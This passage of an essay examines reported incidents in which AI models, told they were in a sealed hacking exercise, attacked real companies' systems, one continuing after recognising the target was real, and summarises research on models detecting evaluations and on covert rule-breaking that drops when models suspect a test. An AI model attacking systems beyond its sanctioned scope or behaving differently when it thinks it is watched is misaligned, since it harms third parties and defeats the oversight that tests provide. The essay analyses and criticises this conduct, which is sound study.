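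Anthropic points out that such exercises commonly include realistic details, so realism is not clear evidence that a target is real. It regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and it said it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Its account is also not quite consistent. It says that the models that recognised a real system and kept going did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but it reports that reasoning in only two of the four Opus runs.

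### Recognising a test

Needham and colleagues had already measured how well models can tell tests from ordinary use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score was the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83. A human comparison group scored 0.92, so people also made some mistakes. Both did better on records of agents at work than on ordinary conversations. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the gap may have changed.

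Recognising a test can also change what a model does. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule. Training the o3 model to reason about a written policy against such actions reduced them from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent of cases. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

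In the 2025 study, models that suspected a test broke fewer rules, and in 2026 models that believed they were in an exercise attacked real companies. These results are consistent, because a test of honesty gives a model a reason to behave well, while a hacking exercise gives it a reason to think that nobody will get hurt. In both cases, the model's behaviour depends on what it takes its situation to be, which is part of what grasping a situation means on the behavioural reading.

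Testers can make use of this limit. If a test and a real case produce the same history, a model has to treat them alike, so its behavior in the test is a fair guide to its behavior outside. This is a good reason to make tests realistic. But a model that has encountered many realistic tests has less reason to treat a realistic target as real.

### Information, training or grasp

False information explains most of what the models did at the start of each run. They had been told there was no internet, and the first real computers they reached looked like the simulated ones they expected. A human security tester whose employer had told her the same thing might well have begun the same way, and nobody would conclude that she could not grasp situations.

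It doesn't explain what Mythos 5 did later, because by then the model had evidence and reasoned badly from it. Of these incidents, the mistake about the date comes closest to a failure that Heidegger would predict. A person who has lived through 2025 does not need proof that it is 2026. A language model's training text stops at some point, which may be why a later date looked staged, though Anthropic doesn't explain the mistake. But the model lacked a reason to trust its clock, and developers can supply one through training or instructions without giving the model a life.

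Mythos 5 also did not need to be certain. Suppose the probability that the target is real is $p$, attacking a real target does harm $L$, and stopping during a genuine exercise costs $c$. Stopping is better whenever $pL > (1-p)c$, or

$$p > \frac{c}{c + L}.$$

If harming a real target is 99 times as bad as wasting an exercise, the model should stop once it thinks the chance that the target is real is above 1 per cent. The model had raised that possibility itself, and stopping would have been acceptable whether or not the target was real, so the limit does not excuse it. Developers may have encouraged the mistake, since a model that stopped at every faint doubt would be useless in these exercises. Anthropic says that clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the problem, and that it will train its models to behave better in such cases.

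Opus 4.7's behaviour is the best evidence a defender of the argument could cite. It recognised that the system was real and kept attacking it, which looks like knowing a fact without seeing why it matters. But people immersed in a situation can behave this way too. A removal man told to clear a flat may realise halfway through that the furniture belongs to somebody else, tell himself that his boss must have arranged it, and carry on loading the van. We would say he deferred too much to his instructions. Training that rewards a model for finishing its task could produce the same fault.

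Like the other two models, the internal research model had no living body, yet it noticed that its situation was not what it had been told and stopped without being asked. It had already broken into a real system by then, and Anthropic warns against concluding much from isolated incidents in which the models saw different evidence. But even one such run counts against the prediction that a system with no needs of its own must keep pursuing a goal after the goal stops making sense. Anthropic also thinks that a human participant would probably have realized the internet was real from the lengths Mythos 5 went to. Researchers could test this guess by giving human security testers the same false assurance and the same screens in a sealed copy of the environment, and recording when they stopped.
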